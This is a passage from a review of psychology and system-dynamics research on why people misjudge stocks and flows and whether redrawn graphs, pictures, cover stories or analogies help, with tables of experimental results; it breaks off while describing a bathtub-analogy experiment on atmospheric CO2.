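# Interventions to improve human reasoning about stocks and flows

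## What error are these interventions meant to correct?

Stock-flow reasoning means working out how a quantity changes over time from the rates at which it is growing and shrinking. A shop manager needs it to judge how full a storeroom will get, given deliveries and sales. Since about 2000, psychologists and researchers in system dynamics (a field that builds computer models of how quantities accumulate and affect one another) have found that many adults do this badly, including adults who have studied mathematics for years. They have tried to improve it with redrawn graphs, familiar comparisons, rewards, feedback, university courses, simulators, and tools for use during a decision.

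In an early test, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water running in and draining out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Only 36% drew it correctly, according to *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007). The patterns were simple, and the students were about as well prepared as any group researchers could hope to recruit.

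### Stocks, flows and accumulation

A stock is a quantity, such as the water in a tub or the people in a store, that exists at a moment and changes only through its flows. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock (an inflow) or draws it down (an outflow). The water in a tub is measured in litres, and its flows are measured in litres per minute. Net flow is inflow minus outflow. The stock rises when net flow is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero.

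Accumulation is the process by which a stock sums its net flow over time. Counted minute by minute, it looks like this:

S(t) = S(t−1) + inflow(t) − outflow(t)

In continuous time, the same rule is S(T) = S(t₀) + ∫ (inflow − outflow) dt, with the integral running from t₀ to T. Nobody needs calculus to use it, since the sign of the net flow shows whether the stock is rising or falling, and its size shows how fast.

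People often fail to see that a stock can keep rising while its inflow falls, as long as the inflow exceeds the outflow. For example, a government that runs a smaller deficit than it did last year still adds to its debt, which shrinks only if the government runs a surplus.

*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) defines stock-flow failure as the inability to infer how a stock behaves from flows that one can read correctly. A person who misreads a graph has a different problem, and a good test has to distinguish between the two problems.

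### The department store task

Much of the later research uses the department store task, which Sterman published in 2002. Participants see how many people enter and leave a store each minute and answer four questions: when did the most people enter, when did the most people leave, when were the most people in the store, and when were the fewest people in the store? The first two questions test whether participants can read the data, and the last two require them to work out how entries and exits accumulate into the number of people in the store.

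Cronin and colleagues also wrote a short version with 12 minutes of data. They gave the flows but not how many people were inside at the start, so the last column below uses an assumed starting number of 20.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | In the store at the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 29 |
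| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The store is fullest, with 32 people, at the end of minutes 6 and 7. It is emptiest, with 8, at the end of minute 12.

Comparing the two flows is enough, and it is faster than keeping a running total. More people enter than leave in each of the first six minutes, the flows are equal in minute 7, and from minute 8 onwards more people leave than enter. The store therefore fills, holds level and then empties, so the number of people inside peaks at minutes 6 and 7. The number must be lowest at either the very beginning or the very end. It is lowest at the end, because the store gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 after it.

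The number of people in the store at the start doesn't matter either. If it is N, the number inside peaks at N + 12 and finishes at N − 12, and the timing is the same for any N. Yet many people tick the box marked "can't be determined" on the answer sheet. They may be thinking, correctly, that nobody can say how many people are in the store, and overlooking that the questions are only about timing.

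The most common error is a systematic one called the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow or net flow. Someone who relies on it would say the store is fullest in minute 2, when the net inflow is largest (+5), and emptiest in minute 9, when the net outflow is largest (−9). Both answers are wrong. At the end of minute 2, the store holds 26 people and is still filling. At the end of minute 9, it holds 21, one more than at the start.

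The heuristic sometimes gives the right answer, which may be part of its appeal. When a net flow grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the stock it feeds is e^(gt)/g plus a constant, which has the same shape. Cronin and colleagues note that the US federal deficit and the national debt both climbed steeply between 1950 and 2005, with a correlation of 0.80 between the annual figures. Anyone who assumed that the debt followed the same path as the deficit would have been wrong only when the deficit began to fall and the debt kept rising.

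### How people do on it

The standard version of the task covers 30 minutes, with larger and more jagged flows. Cronin and colleagues gave it to 173 students at the start of a graduate course in systems thinking and simulation at MIT's Sloan School of Management. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students had about ten minutes to complete the task, and their results had no consequences for them. The researchers accepted any answer within one minute of the correct one.

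On the two flow questions, 96% and 95% of students answered correctly. On the stock questions, 44% correctly identified the minute when the stock was highest, and 31% the minute when it was lowest. Half the students saw the stock questions first, but the order made no difference.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores because the key points on the graph fall at well-separated minutes. Entries peak at minute 4 and net inflow at minute 8. The curves cross at minute 13, when the store is fullest. Net outflow peaks at minute 17 and departures at minute 21, and the store is emptiest at minute 30. Asked when the store was fullest, 29% of the students chose minute 8 and only 3.5% chose minute 4. Asked when it was emptiest, 30% chose minute 17. So most of the students who answered wrongly had taken departures into account, but they found the widest gap between the two curves and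 mistook it for the number of people in the store.

Another 17% said the fullest minute could not be determined, and 25% said the same of the emptiest. About 7% put the emptiest moment at the start, which is a much better wrong answer because a person could reach it by seeing that the store fills and then empties, and misjudging only whether more people entered than left. That judgement should have been easy, since the researchers had drawn the area between the curves after minute 13 twice as large as the area before it. When they asked 12 support staff at the school which area was larger, all 12 answered correctly.

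The correlation heuristic explains more of the failures in some groups than in others. Among the MIT students who misidentified the minute when the stock was highest, about half chose the peak of net inflow. When Cronin and colleagues tested 47 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates on the same pattern of flows, 33% of the wrong answers were that peak and 40% were "can't be determined". The second group is small, but its results are a reason to distinguish stock-flow failure, which is the wrong inference, from the correlation heuristic, which is one common way people arrive at it.

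### Drawing the whole path

Someone who chooses a single minute may believe that the number of people in the store follows the net flow throughout the half-hour, or may simply have picked the most conspicuous point on the graph. To distinguish between these explanations, Cronin and colleagues asked another 282 students from the same MIT course to draw the number of people in the store over the 30 minutes, on a blank graph directly under the graph of the flows. A dot marked the starting level. Neither graph had numbers on its vertical axis, so the task required no calculation.

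Each student saw one of eight flow patterns. A drawing passed if it went up, down or level when the net flow was positive, negative or zero, and if it grew steeper or flatter as the size of the net flow increased or decreased. The researchers did not penalize wrong quantities or starting points.

| Flows shown | Correct drawings | Wrong drawings that copied a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Both flows constant | 83% | 33% |
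| Both flows falling, gap between them constant | 78% | 56% |
| Inflow rising in a straight line, below a constant outflow | 58% | 69% |
| Inflow rising in a straight line, above a constant outflow | 44% | 89% |
| Inflow falling in a straight line, above a constant outflow | 56% | 80% |
| Curved inflow, net flow negative | 31% | 56% |
| Curved inflow, net flow positive | 53% | 57% |
| S-shaped inflow, above a constant outflow | 19% | 89% |

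Overall, 54% of students drew a correct path, and 71% of the wrong drawings matched the inflow or the net flow. Each pattern had only 33 to 37 students, so the figures in any single row are imprecise, but the drop from the top of the table to the bottom is large.

The fourth row is the clearest case. The inflow rises in a straight line above a constant outflow, so each minute adds more people than the last and the store's population should curve upwards. Nearly nine in ten of those who got it wrong drew a straight rising line, the same shape as the inflow. In the fifth row the inflow falls but stays above the outflow, so the population rises more and more slowly. A third of the wrong drawings were straight lines going down, and almost half were straight lines going up. The students who drew rising lines had seen that the store was filling but still copied the inflow's straight line, with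 its slope reversed. The 71% appears to include these inverted copies.

The 71% is a share of the wrong drawings, which were 46% of the total, so about a third of all the students (0.46 × 0.71 ≈ 0.33) copied a flow. The paper's introduction refers to a "large majority" who assume that the stock is correlated with the inflow. That describes the students whose drawings were wrong but is too strong for the whole class.

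### The climate stabilization task

A few students made a more obvious mistake on the easiest pattern, where both flows were constant and unequal, by drawing a horizontal line for the number of people in the store. This is a mass-balance violation, an answer in which a stock stays level although its inflow and outflow differ. The line could be correct only if people vanished from the store or appeared in it without entering.

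People make the same mistake far more often when the stock is carbon dioxide. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 graduate students at MIT the climate stabilization task. The students first read a description of the climate system taken from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summary for policymakers. In one scenario, the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere rises gradually to 400 parts per million and then levels off by 2100. The students sketched how much CO2 oceans and plants would remove each year, and then the human emissions that would produce this path.

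The concentration is the stock, emissions are the inflow and removal is the outflow. The concentration levels off only when emissions equal removal. The students knew that emissions were roughly double removal, so if removal held steady, emissions would have to fall by about half. They needed no climate science to get this right, because the researchers judged each emissions curve against the student's own estimate of removal, and accepted any estimate as long as emissions fell or removal rose until the two were equal.

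Of the 212 students, 84% drew curves that broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds kept emissions permanently above removal, even though the concentration was supposed to stabilise. In a typical drawing, emissions rise slightly and level off, much as the concentration does in the scenario. This is the correlation heuristic again, and here it leads to a violation of mass balance. Sterman and Booth Sweeney argue that the belief that levelling off emissions is enough to level off the concentration supports waiting, because it implies that a government could put off cuts until the damage was plain and then stabilise the climate quickly.

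The 84% is not directly comparable with the department store scores. In the climate task, people infer flows from a stock, which is the reverse of the department store task. They also have to read a page of text first, and their existing beliefs about climate change may affect their answers.

### Why people make the error

Researchers disagree about why people misjudge stocks and flows. Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people do not grasp the principle that a stock rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow. In earlier work, Cronin and Gonzalez put more weight on the graph, which shows the flows but leaves people to imagine the stock. Nearly all the wrong answers in their first experiment fell on one of the graph's four most conspicuous points. Fischer and Gonzalez, in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, propose that people process the problem differently,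 with some taking in the whole pattern and others going through it detail by detail. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, depart furthest from the first view, reporting that results can reverse completely depending on the description, the wording of the questions and the graphs. If the presentation is at fault, improving it should fix most of the errors, whereas people who lack the principle need to be taught it.

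### What an intervention can change

The simplest thing an intervention can change is a person's answer to the problem they are given. Most experiments measure this as the share of correct answers to the two stock questions, which depends heavily on who is answering. A group of George Mason University undergraduates scored 19% and 22% on a different 30-minute graph, compared with the 44% and 31% at MIT. An untreated group from the same population is therefore a better comparison for a remedy than a baseline from another university. Scores on the flow questions also matter, because a new format that lowers them has made the data harder to read.

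An intervention can also change the kind of error students make without changing their scores. A student who would have named minute 8 but now ticks "can't be determined" has given up the correlation heuristic but still cannot accumulate the flows. Something similar happened when Cronin and colleagues replaced line graphs with tables or text. Fewer of the wrong answers fell on the peaks of net flow, but the share of right answers did not rise. Right-or-wrong marking can also miss real improvement. A student who used to draw a level line for a stock that is filling, and now draws a straight rising line where the answer is a curve, has learned which way the stock moves, but both drawings score zero. One advantage of the drawing task, which researchers later used to measure the effect of a course, is that it shows this partial progress.

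Transfer is the use of what was learned on one problem to solve a different one. Without it, a person may have learned only that the answer to the store question is minute 13. How much a successful transfer shows depends on how different the second problem is. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, distinguish surface similarity from behavioral similarity. Two problems about people in a store are similar on the surface, even if one store fills steadily and the other fills and then empties. A store and a bathtub differ on the surface, but their contents may rise and fall in the same way. Someone who practises on the store and then solves the bathtub has carried over something about how stocks behave, whereas someone who solves only a second store problem may have carried over a procedure for reading store graphs. The delay before the test also matters,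 because a test five minutes after a lesson measures something different from a test five months after it.

Last come decisions: whether a person who reasons better about a stock also manages one better, by ordering the right amount of inventory, say, or by cutting a harvest before the fish run out. It is tempting to assume so. O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 studies published between 2010 and 2024 and found that researchers had measured quite different things under the heading of learning. Thirteen of the studies tested reasoning, with stock-flow problems among the methods. Eight measured performance in a decision task, such as how close people came to a target or how steady they kept a simulated system. (A single researcher did the coding, so the counts are approximate.)

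O'Neill and colleagues warn against using either measure as a substitute for the other. People can decide well with a partial grasp of a system if they understand the few relationships that matter most. They can also improve over repeated rounds of a simulation because they have got used to its controls. And a person who draws a flawless curve on paper may still order too much stock. The review found little field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions.

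## Does showing the data differently help?

Some researchers suspect that people understand accumulation well enough but are misled by the usual graph, which shows only the flows. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015), in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats*, expected people to make fewer errors without graphs and coordinate systems. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, attributes most of the failure to the format of the task.

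If this is right, showing the same flows in a clearer format should produce more correct answers about the stock, without any teaching. People should also read the flows at least as well as before. If people instead lack the principle, a new format may change which wrong answer they give, but it shouldn't help many of them find the right one.

A designer can redraw the flows and leave the viewer to work out the stock, or calculate the stock and plot it. Either would do for someone who only wants to know when the store was fullest. But a plot of the stock can't test whether viewers can work out a stock from its flows, because the designer has already done that for them. The experiments on stores, bathtubs and carbon dioxide all redrew the flows without showing the stock.

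### Lines, bars, tables and text

Cronin and colleagues gave the 12-minute version of the department store task to 271 students from the graduate course at MIT. They randomly assigned each student a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written paragraph, all containing the same 24 numbers.

The researchers had reasons to think each alternative might help. A table or a paragraph gives exact numbers, so readers don't have to estimate them from an axis before adding them up. A table also lines the numbers up for subtraction. Bars suit a count of separate people over a whole minute better than a line does, because a line suggests something continuous, like running water.

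| Format | Students analysed | Most entering | Most leaving | Most in store | Fewest in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 94% | 87% | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 95% | 95% | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 78 | 83% | 77% | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 59 | 86% | 75% | 47% | 42% |

Showing the data as tables or text instead of graphs did not improve answers about the stock. Students given tables or text answered the two stock questions correctly 51% and 44% of the time, compared with 61% and 48% for students given either of the two kinds of graph. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .14 and .54). On the flow questions, students with tables or text did clearly worse than students with graphs. Since graphs made the flows easier to read, difficulty reading graphs is a poor explanation for the errors about the stock.

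Bars looked more promising. Students who saw them did 17 percentage points better than the line-graph group on "most in store" (p = .07) and 14 points better on "fewest" (p = .16). Cronin and colleagues call this weak support at best. The gaps are fairly large, though, and groups of about 60 are too small to measure them well. By a standard approximation, the true difference on "most in store" could be anything from about zero to 34 points. That comparison was also one of several in the experiment, which makes a chance result more likely. Bars may therefore do nothing or help a good deal, and repeating the experiment with a few hundred students per format could settle the question. Even if the gain is real, 31% of this highly educated group still got the easier stock question wrong.

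Showing less data didn't clearly help either. Students who saw the short line graph scored 52% and 41% on the stock questions, compared with 44% and 31% for those who saw the 30-minute graph, which has 60 numbers. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two groups took the course in different years, so the comparison was not randomized.

### Why the errors changed more than the scores

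On a line graph, anyone can see the minute when the gap between inflow and outflow is widest. Finding that minute in a table takes 12 subtractions and a comparison of the results. A student who believes that the store is fullest when net inflow is greatest can therefore read the wrong answer directly from a graph but has to calculate it from a table. The wrong answers to the "most in store" question are consistent with this explanation.

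| Wrong answer | Line graph | Bar graph | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of greatest net inflow | 44% | 16% | 3% | 6% |
| "Can't be determined" | 48% | 68% | 58% | 48% |
| Anything else | 8% | 15% | 38% | 45% |

These are shares of the wrong answers, and some columns add up to less than 100% because of rounding. Of all the students, between about a fifth and a quarter chose "can't be determined" in every format. Roughly another fifth of the line-graph group picked the minute of greatest net inflow. Almost nobody with a table or text did, yet these students were right no more often, because more of them named some other wrong minute, such as the first, the last or the one with the most arrivals. Removing an attractive wrong answer did not show students how to find the right one. Bars may be an exception, since fewer students with bars chose the peak of net inflow and more were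 right, but that depends on the same uncertain 17 points.

Cronin and Gonzalez had already found something similar by changing the shape of the lines. They gave 71 students two graphs each, covering either 5 or 21 minutes. In some graphs both lines rose throughout, and in others both rose to a distractor peak halfway and then fell. The two lines always ran parallel, so the store filled or emptied at a constant rate and had to be fullest at one end of the period and emptiest at the other. With five minutes of data, students needed only addition and subtraction to work this out.

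People answered only 36% or 37% of the stock questions correctly on the five-minute graphs, and between 23% and 42% on the 21-minute graphs. Neither the graph's length nor its peak had a reliable effect. But 56% of people answered "cannot be determined" when the lines were parallel, compared with about 11% in an earlier experiment with the original graph.

When the lines are parallel, arrivals and departures peak in the same minute, so a person who judges by the peaks would have to say that the store was fullest and emptiest at once. Cronin and Gonzalez think participants probably noticed that this was impossible but couldn't work out the right answer, so they gave up.

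A third experiment, with 36 management students, complicated the explanation. On one graph, the gap between the flows was widest at a single minute and narrowest at several. Cronin and Gonzalez expected more people to say "cannot be determined" about the emptiest moment, for which no single minute stood out. Instead, about half said it about each moment (13 of 23 for the emptiest and 12 of 23 for the fullest). People may treat the two questions as a pair and give up on both.

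The paper concludes that the graph is the critical source of difficulty because it directs attention to the flows. I think this conclusion is too strong. Redrawing the graph changed which wrong answer people chose, but none of the redrawn graphs produced more right answers. Cronin and Gonzalez also suggest that people calculate the stock as inflow minus outflow and forget to add what was there before. If so, a clearer line graph will not help, because people are using the wrong formula.

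### Making the areas easier to compare

The area between the two lines shows how many people the store has gained or lost, so a reader could answer both stock questions by comparing areas, without adding anything up. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) tested whether making these areas more obvious would help. They drew 18 versions of the 30-minute graph and recruited 957 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

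In every version the store filled and then emptied, which meant that the researchers could change the look of the flows while keeping the general shape of the stock's path. The lines crossed at minute 10, 15 or 20. The larger area was two, three or four times the size of the smaller one, and it came either before or after the crossing. (When it came before, the store gained more people than it later lost, so it was emptiest at the start.)

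Participants first judged which area was larger in all 18 graphs and were right about 98% of the time. Each then answered the four department store questions about one version, chosen at random. On the two flow questions, 96% and 93% answered correctly, but only 18% and 13% did on the two stock questions. Neither the crossing point nor the size or position of the larger area predicted success, even when one area was four times the size of the other.

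People who judged the areas more accurately did no better on the stock questions either, but this comparison is weak because so few people judged the areas poorly. The low scores on the stock questions are more informative. Most participants did not use the areas to work out how many people were in the store, even though they could see which area was larger and had just spent 18 trials looking at areas. Everyone did the area task first, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

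Of the 782 wrong answers about the fullest minute, 38% named the minute with the greatest net inflow, 13% named the minute with the most arrivals, and 33% were "can't be determined". Most of these were familiar errors. Gonzalez and colleagues made the useful feature of the graph easier to see, but people also have to know that it is useful.

All 18 versions were still line graphs, however. Two research groups have had more success with pictures.

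### Drawing the flows as objects

Dutt and Gonzalez (2011), in *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity*, gave 132 adults in Pittsburgh a problem about either marbles in a container or CO2 in the atmosphere. The inflow was 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 units over five periods, and the outflow stayed at 2. The stock started at 10 units, so its level after each period was 10, 12, 16, 22 and 30, a curve that bends upwards. Someone using the correlation heuristic would expect a straight line, like the inflow.

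Some participants saw the flows on a graph. Others saw a series of drawings in which numbered circles entered and left a container in each period. The container was opaque, so the stock was still hidden. Everyone then sketched the stock on a blank graph.

Of the people shown the graph, 52% drew a straight line that matched the inflow, compared with 9% of those shown the pictures. The correct sketch ended at 30 units, while the average sketch ended at 24.7 in the graph group and 28.8 in the picture group. Pictures reduced the rate of this straight-line error from 72% to 16% in the CO2 setting and from 40% to 5% in the marble setting.

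A second experiment, with another 132 people, used only CO2 and added a text version with the numbers in a table. It also included a harder problem, in which the inflow fell from 10 to 2 while the outflow stayed at 2. The stock began at 20 units and should have reached 40 in both problems.

| Problem | Measure | Graph | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow rising | Sketches that matched the inflow's shape | 73% | 69% | 12% |
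| Inflow rising | Average final stock (correct: 40) | 27.6 | 27.9 | 38.6 |
| Inflow falling | Sketches that matched the inflow's shape | 61% | 56% | 33% |
| Inflow falling | Average final stock (correct: 40) | 18.8 | 17.8 | 27.1 |

The people who read the text had exact numbers but did no better than those who saw the graph, so numbers alone can't explain why the pictures worked. The pictures more likely helped because they show the steps of the calculation in order, starting with the container, then how much goes in and how much comes out. This restores the step that Cronin and Gonzalez think people skip, which is starting from the amount already there.

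Dutt and Gonzalez compared each group with the correct answer but did not test the pictures directly against the graph. This hardly matters for the rising inflow, where the percentages imply that 3 of 26 people copied the inflow's shape with pictures and 19 of 26 with the graph, a gap far too big to be chance. For the falling inflow they imply 6 of 18 and 11 of 18, which could be chance. That uncertainty is unfortunate because the falling inflow matters more for climate policy, which aims to reduce emissions. The stock should have doubled in that case, but people given the graph or the text drew it ending slightly below where it began, on average. People given pictures drew it rising on average, but only about a third as far as it should have.

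In *Does the Modification of the Representation Format Affect Stock-Flow-Thinking?*, Brockhaus, Arnold and colleagues (2013) drew each minute's flow as a small stock, either a little tub holding that minute's water or a group of people getting on or off a bus. Three groups of 30 students solved three problems, one group with tubs, one with buses and one with ordinary line graphs. Depending on the problem, 57% to 83% of the students with pictures were right, compared with 23% to 30% of those with line graphs.

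These are very large gains, but the researchers also changed the answer sheet. Students with line graphs drew a curve on empty axes. Students in the tub group marked the water level in a row of empty tubs, one for each minute, and those in the bus group filled in boxes to show how many passengers were on board. Both of these groups had to work out the stock themselves, but having to record it for every minute is a strong prompt to keep a running total. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the answer sheet.

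A picture that only illustrates the problem seems to help much less than one that shows the data, as the new pictures by Brockhaus and colleagues did. Two of these researchers had previously added a schematic drawing, such as one of a bathtub, and the group counts that among the attempts that helped slightly or not at all.

In the same study, men did much better than women with line graphs, but the difference almost disappeared with pictures. Each group had only 30 students, so the result needs to be replicated, but it may mean that scores on the standard task partly reflect how comfortable people are with graphs.

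In a follow-up, *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, Brockhaus and Sedlmeier removed the drawing and asked 149 Chemnitz students when a village's population was largest and smallest, given its births and deaths. They varied how they displayed the flows and, in some versions, also marked the difference between births and deaths.

| Format of the flows | Correct, difference unmarked | Correct, difference marked |
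|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 30% | (not tested) |
| Identical stick figures | 48% | 41% |
| Babies and coffins | 53% | 44% |

Pictures still helped, but less than before, and about half the answers were wrong. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier think the earlier pictures had led people to calculate the stock at each moment, which they had less reason to do when they only had to name the largest and smallest. That seems right to me, and it makes the first result weaker evidence that people had understood accumulation all along. Still, a display that gets people to do the sum is useful to anyone who needs a correct answer, at least across a dozen periods. Dutt and Gonzalez admit that their own pictures would be impractical for much longer series.

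Marking the difference between births and deaths did not improve scores, even though people only need to know which is larger to tell whether the population is growing. Scores were lower with the marking, but the drop could be chance (p = .19). The marking may have lowered scores by making the largest difference stand out, which is the answer people reach when they use the correlation heuristic.

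The 2013 experiment also tested transfer by giving every student two more problems, with ordinary line graphs, after the first three. Students who had just worked with tubs or buses did no better on these than students who had used line graphs throughout. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the tub and bus groups had reached the right answers minutes earlier. They could do the sum when the format made the steps clear, but did not see that the new problems needed the same sum.

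### Plotting the stock itself

A designer who has the figures can plot the stock directly, so that viewers don't have to work it out from the flows. Spiller and colleagues (2019), in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, give an example from US employment statistics. Organizing for Action, the successor to Barack Obama's campaign organisation, charted the number of jobs gained or lost each month, a net flow, while a Bloomberg News journalist charted the number of people employed, a stock. Anyone who knows the starting level can turn either chart into the other, but Spiller and colleagues argue that people's judgements can still depend on which one they see.

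If the department store graph had a line for the number of people inside, students could answer "when were the most people in the store?" by finding that line's highest point. More than nine in ten MIT students could find the highest point on the lines for arrivals and departures, so they could presumably find it on this one. But they would be reading the answer rather than working it out, which would not help them the next time they saw only flows.

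Plotting the stock also doesn't help people work out what the flows must do. Students in the climate stabilization task were shown the path of the stock, and most still drew flows that could not have produced it. A chart with the flows directly above the stock might help with both kinds of question, but none of these experiments tested one.

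## Does a familiar comparison or a different wording help?

Most adults can run a bath without overflowing it, and most know that spending more than they earn will put them in debt. Because people seem to understand some stocks well enough, several researchers have tried to use that everyday knowledge to help with the problems people get wrong. The simplest method is to change the cover story, so that a graph of shoppers becomes a graph of bathwater. Researchers can also keep the original problem and add an explicit analogy to something familiar, as climate scientists do when they compare the atmosphere to a bathtub. In other experiments, researchers ask people to compare two problems and write down what they share, in the hope that they will find the principle themselves.

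### A different cover story

Psychologists already knew that a new story can make a hard logic problem much easier. People struggle with a rule about vowels and even numbers on cards, but do far better when the same logic applies to employees who take a weekday off and have to make it up at the weekend. Cronin and colleagues wondered whether people likewise understand accumulation but don't recognise it in a problem about a department store.

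Forty-seven Carnegie Mellon undergraduates each received the 30-minute graph with one of three stories. The lines showed people entering and leaving a store, water running into and out of a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction. In the car version, the stock is the distance between the cars, which drivers watch all the time, whereas hardly anyone keeps count of the people in a store.

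| Story | Students | Correct on highest stock | Correct on lowest stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to support Cronin and colleagues' conclusion that familiar stories do not improve performance. Across the bathtub and car stories, 31% of students found the highest point, compared with 22% for the store. By a standard approximation, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 34. Researchers would need about 140 students per story to have a good chance of detecting a real gain of 15 points. Still, a bathtub story is very unlikely to solve the problem for nearly everyone, since only 3 of 13 students could say when the tub was fullest.

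Running a bath may also be poorer preparation than it seems. Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013) point out in *Managing our Debt* that a person running a bath usually decides only when to turn off the tap. The plug is in, so the outflow is zero and the person doesn't have to follow two changing rates at once.

People should have a better chance with a story from their own field. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, tested 180 medical students and 180 students from a non-medical school in the same city. Each student saw the standard graph with one of six stories, four of them medical, so about 30 students from each school saw each story.

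| Story (inflow, outflow) | Highest stock: medical | Highest stock: other | Lowest stock: medical | Lowest stock: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fluids (drip, urine) | 33% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| Bone (cells that build it, cells that remove it) | 14% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Blood glucose (glucagon, insulin) | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature (efforts to warm up, efforts to cool down) | 7% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
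| Weight (energy eaten, energy used) | 47% | 30% | 41% | 23% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% | 59% | 27% |

The medical students did better overall, but their largest leads were on the questions about the store and the highest level of body fluids. On bone, glucose and temperature, they did about as badly as everyone else. Time spent in medical school made no difference, although these students had completed only a year and a half on average. They also answered online while the others answered on paper, which may have affected the comparison between the two schools.

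The cover story can greatly affect how well people do. With an identical graph, 69% of medical students found the highest point when it concerned shoppers and 6% when it concerned glucose, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The specialised stories here mostly made performance worse.

The labels may be part of the reason. People entering a store are the inflow, but glucagon and insulin are hormones that regulate glucose, so a student first has to translate them into glucose added and removed. Medical knowledge may also have made the results worse. About 16% of the medical students said the stock was highest when the outflow peaked, an answer that only one of the 173 MIT students gave about the store. That answer would be sensible for a real body, which releases the most insulin when glucose is high and sweats the most when it is hot. Brunstein and colleagues do not break the errors down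 by story, so this is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the poor results on bone.

### Comparing two problems

Even with a well-chosen story, people have to notice the principle on their own. Research on negotiation suggested that comparing cases could help. According to Gonzalez and Wong, people who compared two cases that called for the same strategy were three times as likely to use it in a later negotiation.

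Gonzalez and Wong tried this with stocks in two experiments, with 63 and 83 participants. Everyone first worked through one problem about a water tank and one about a bank account. The instructions stated when each stock rose, when it fell, and when it was highest and lowest. Participants sketched the stock, wrote down what the two problems had in common, and looked for a general principle. Then they answered the department store questions.

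The researchers varied how closely the two practice problems resembled the store problem. A practice problem behaved like the store if its stock rose, peaked and then fell to slightly below where it had started. It looked like the store if its graph covered 30 periods with similar values, whatever the stock did. The tank and the account had identical graphs in the first experiment, but in the second their graphs could differ from each other as well as from the store's.

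| Practice problems | Experiment 1: most in store | Experiment 1: fewest in store | Experiment 2: most in store | Experiment 2: fewest in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved and looked like the store | 75% | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| Behaved like it, looked different | 50% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Looked like it, behaved differently | 39% | 33% | 62% | 71% |
| Neither | 46% | 46% | 60% | 40% |

Participants in the top row may have done well because they remembered the answers. They had just practiced on graphs that were essentially the store graph with new labels, and the instructions had already told them the minutes at which the stock was highest and lowest. Gonzalez and Wong acknowledge that practice may explain this result.

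The second row tests analogy most directly, because those participants had to recognise the same behaviour in a graph that looked different. Across the two experiments, 19 of these 35 participants (54%) correctly said when the store was fullest, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) whose practice problems resembled the store problem in neither behaviour nor appearance. For the emptiest minute, the figures were 54% and 42%, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group compared two problems, so the experiments also cannot show whether doing so is better than doing nothing.

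Gonzalez and Wong are more optimistic because of the results for people who sketched the stock wrongly during practice. In the second experiment, 67% of these people found the minute when the store was fullest if their practice problems behaved like the store, compared with 23% if the problems did not. For the emptiest minute, the figures were 75% and 31%. The first experiment showed a similar pattern. These are large gains among the people who most need help, but only 49 people across the two experiments made such errors. Of the 23 whose practice problems behaved like the store, 14 had seen essentially the same graph as the store's, so memory could again explain much of the gain.

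In the first experiment, 38% of participants sketched the wrong shape for both stocks, even though the instructions described when each one rose, peaked and fell.

### Saying what the atmosphere is like

A teacher who doubts that people will notice a resemblance can point it out. In an analogy, as Gentner and Smith (2012) describe it, people use a familiar situation as a model for a less familiar one and match the relations in the two. If a bathtub is the model for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the tap corresponds to emissions, the drain to natural removal, and the water level to the concentration. A new cover story that presents only the bathtub requires no matching.

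In *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, Guy, Kashima and colleagues had participants match each element of a bathtub story to its counterpart in the atmosphere. In the story, a chemical accident forces a householder to flush contaminated water through the bath. The householder finds the tub nearly overflowing, turns the tap down, sees that the water is still rising, but more slowly, and keeps adjusting the tap until the level holds. Participants read this story and then a passage about carbon before doing the matching.

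The next test was a simplified version of the climate stabilization task. Emissions were 7.8 gigatonnes of carbon a year and removal was 3.1, and participants had to say what rate of emissions would stabilize CO2 by 2030. The correct answer is 3.1. Some participants saw the two rates on a line graph and others read them in a couple of sentences.

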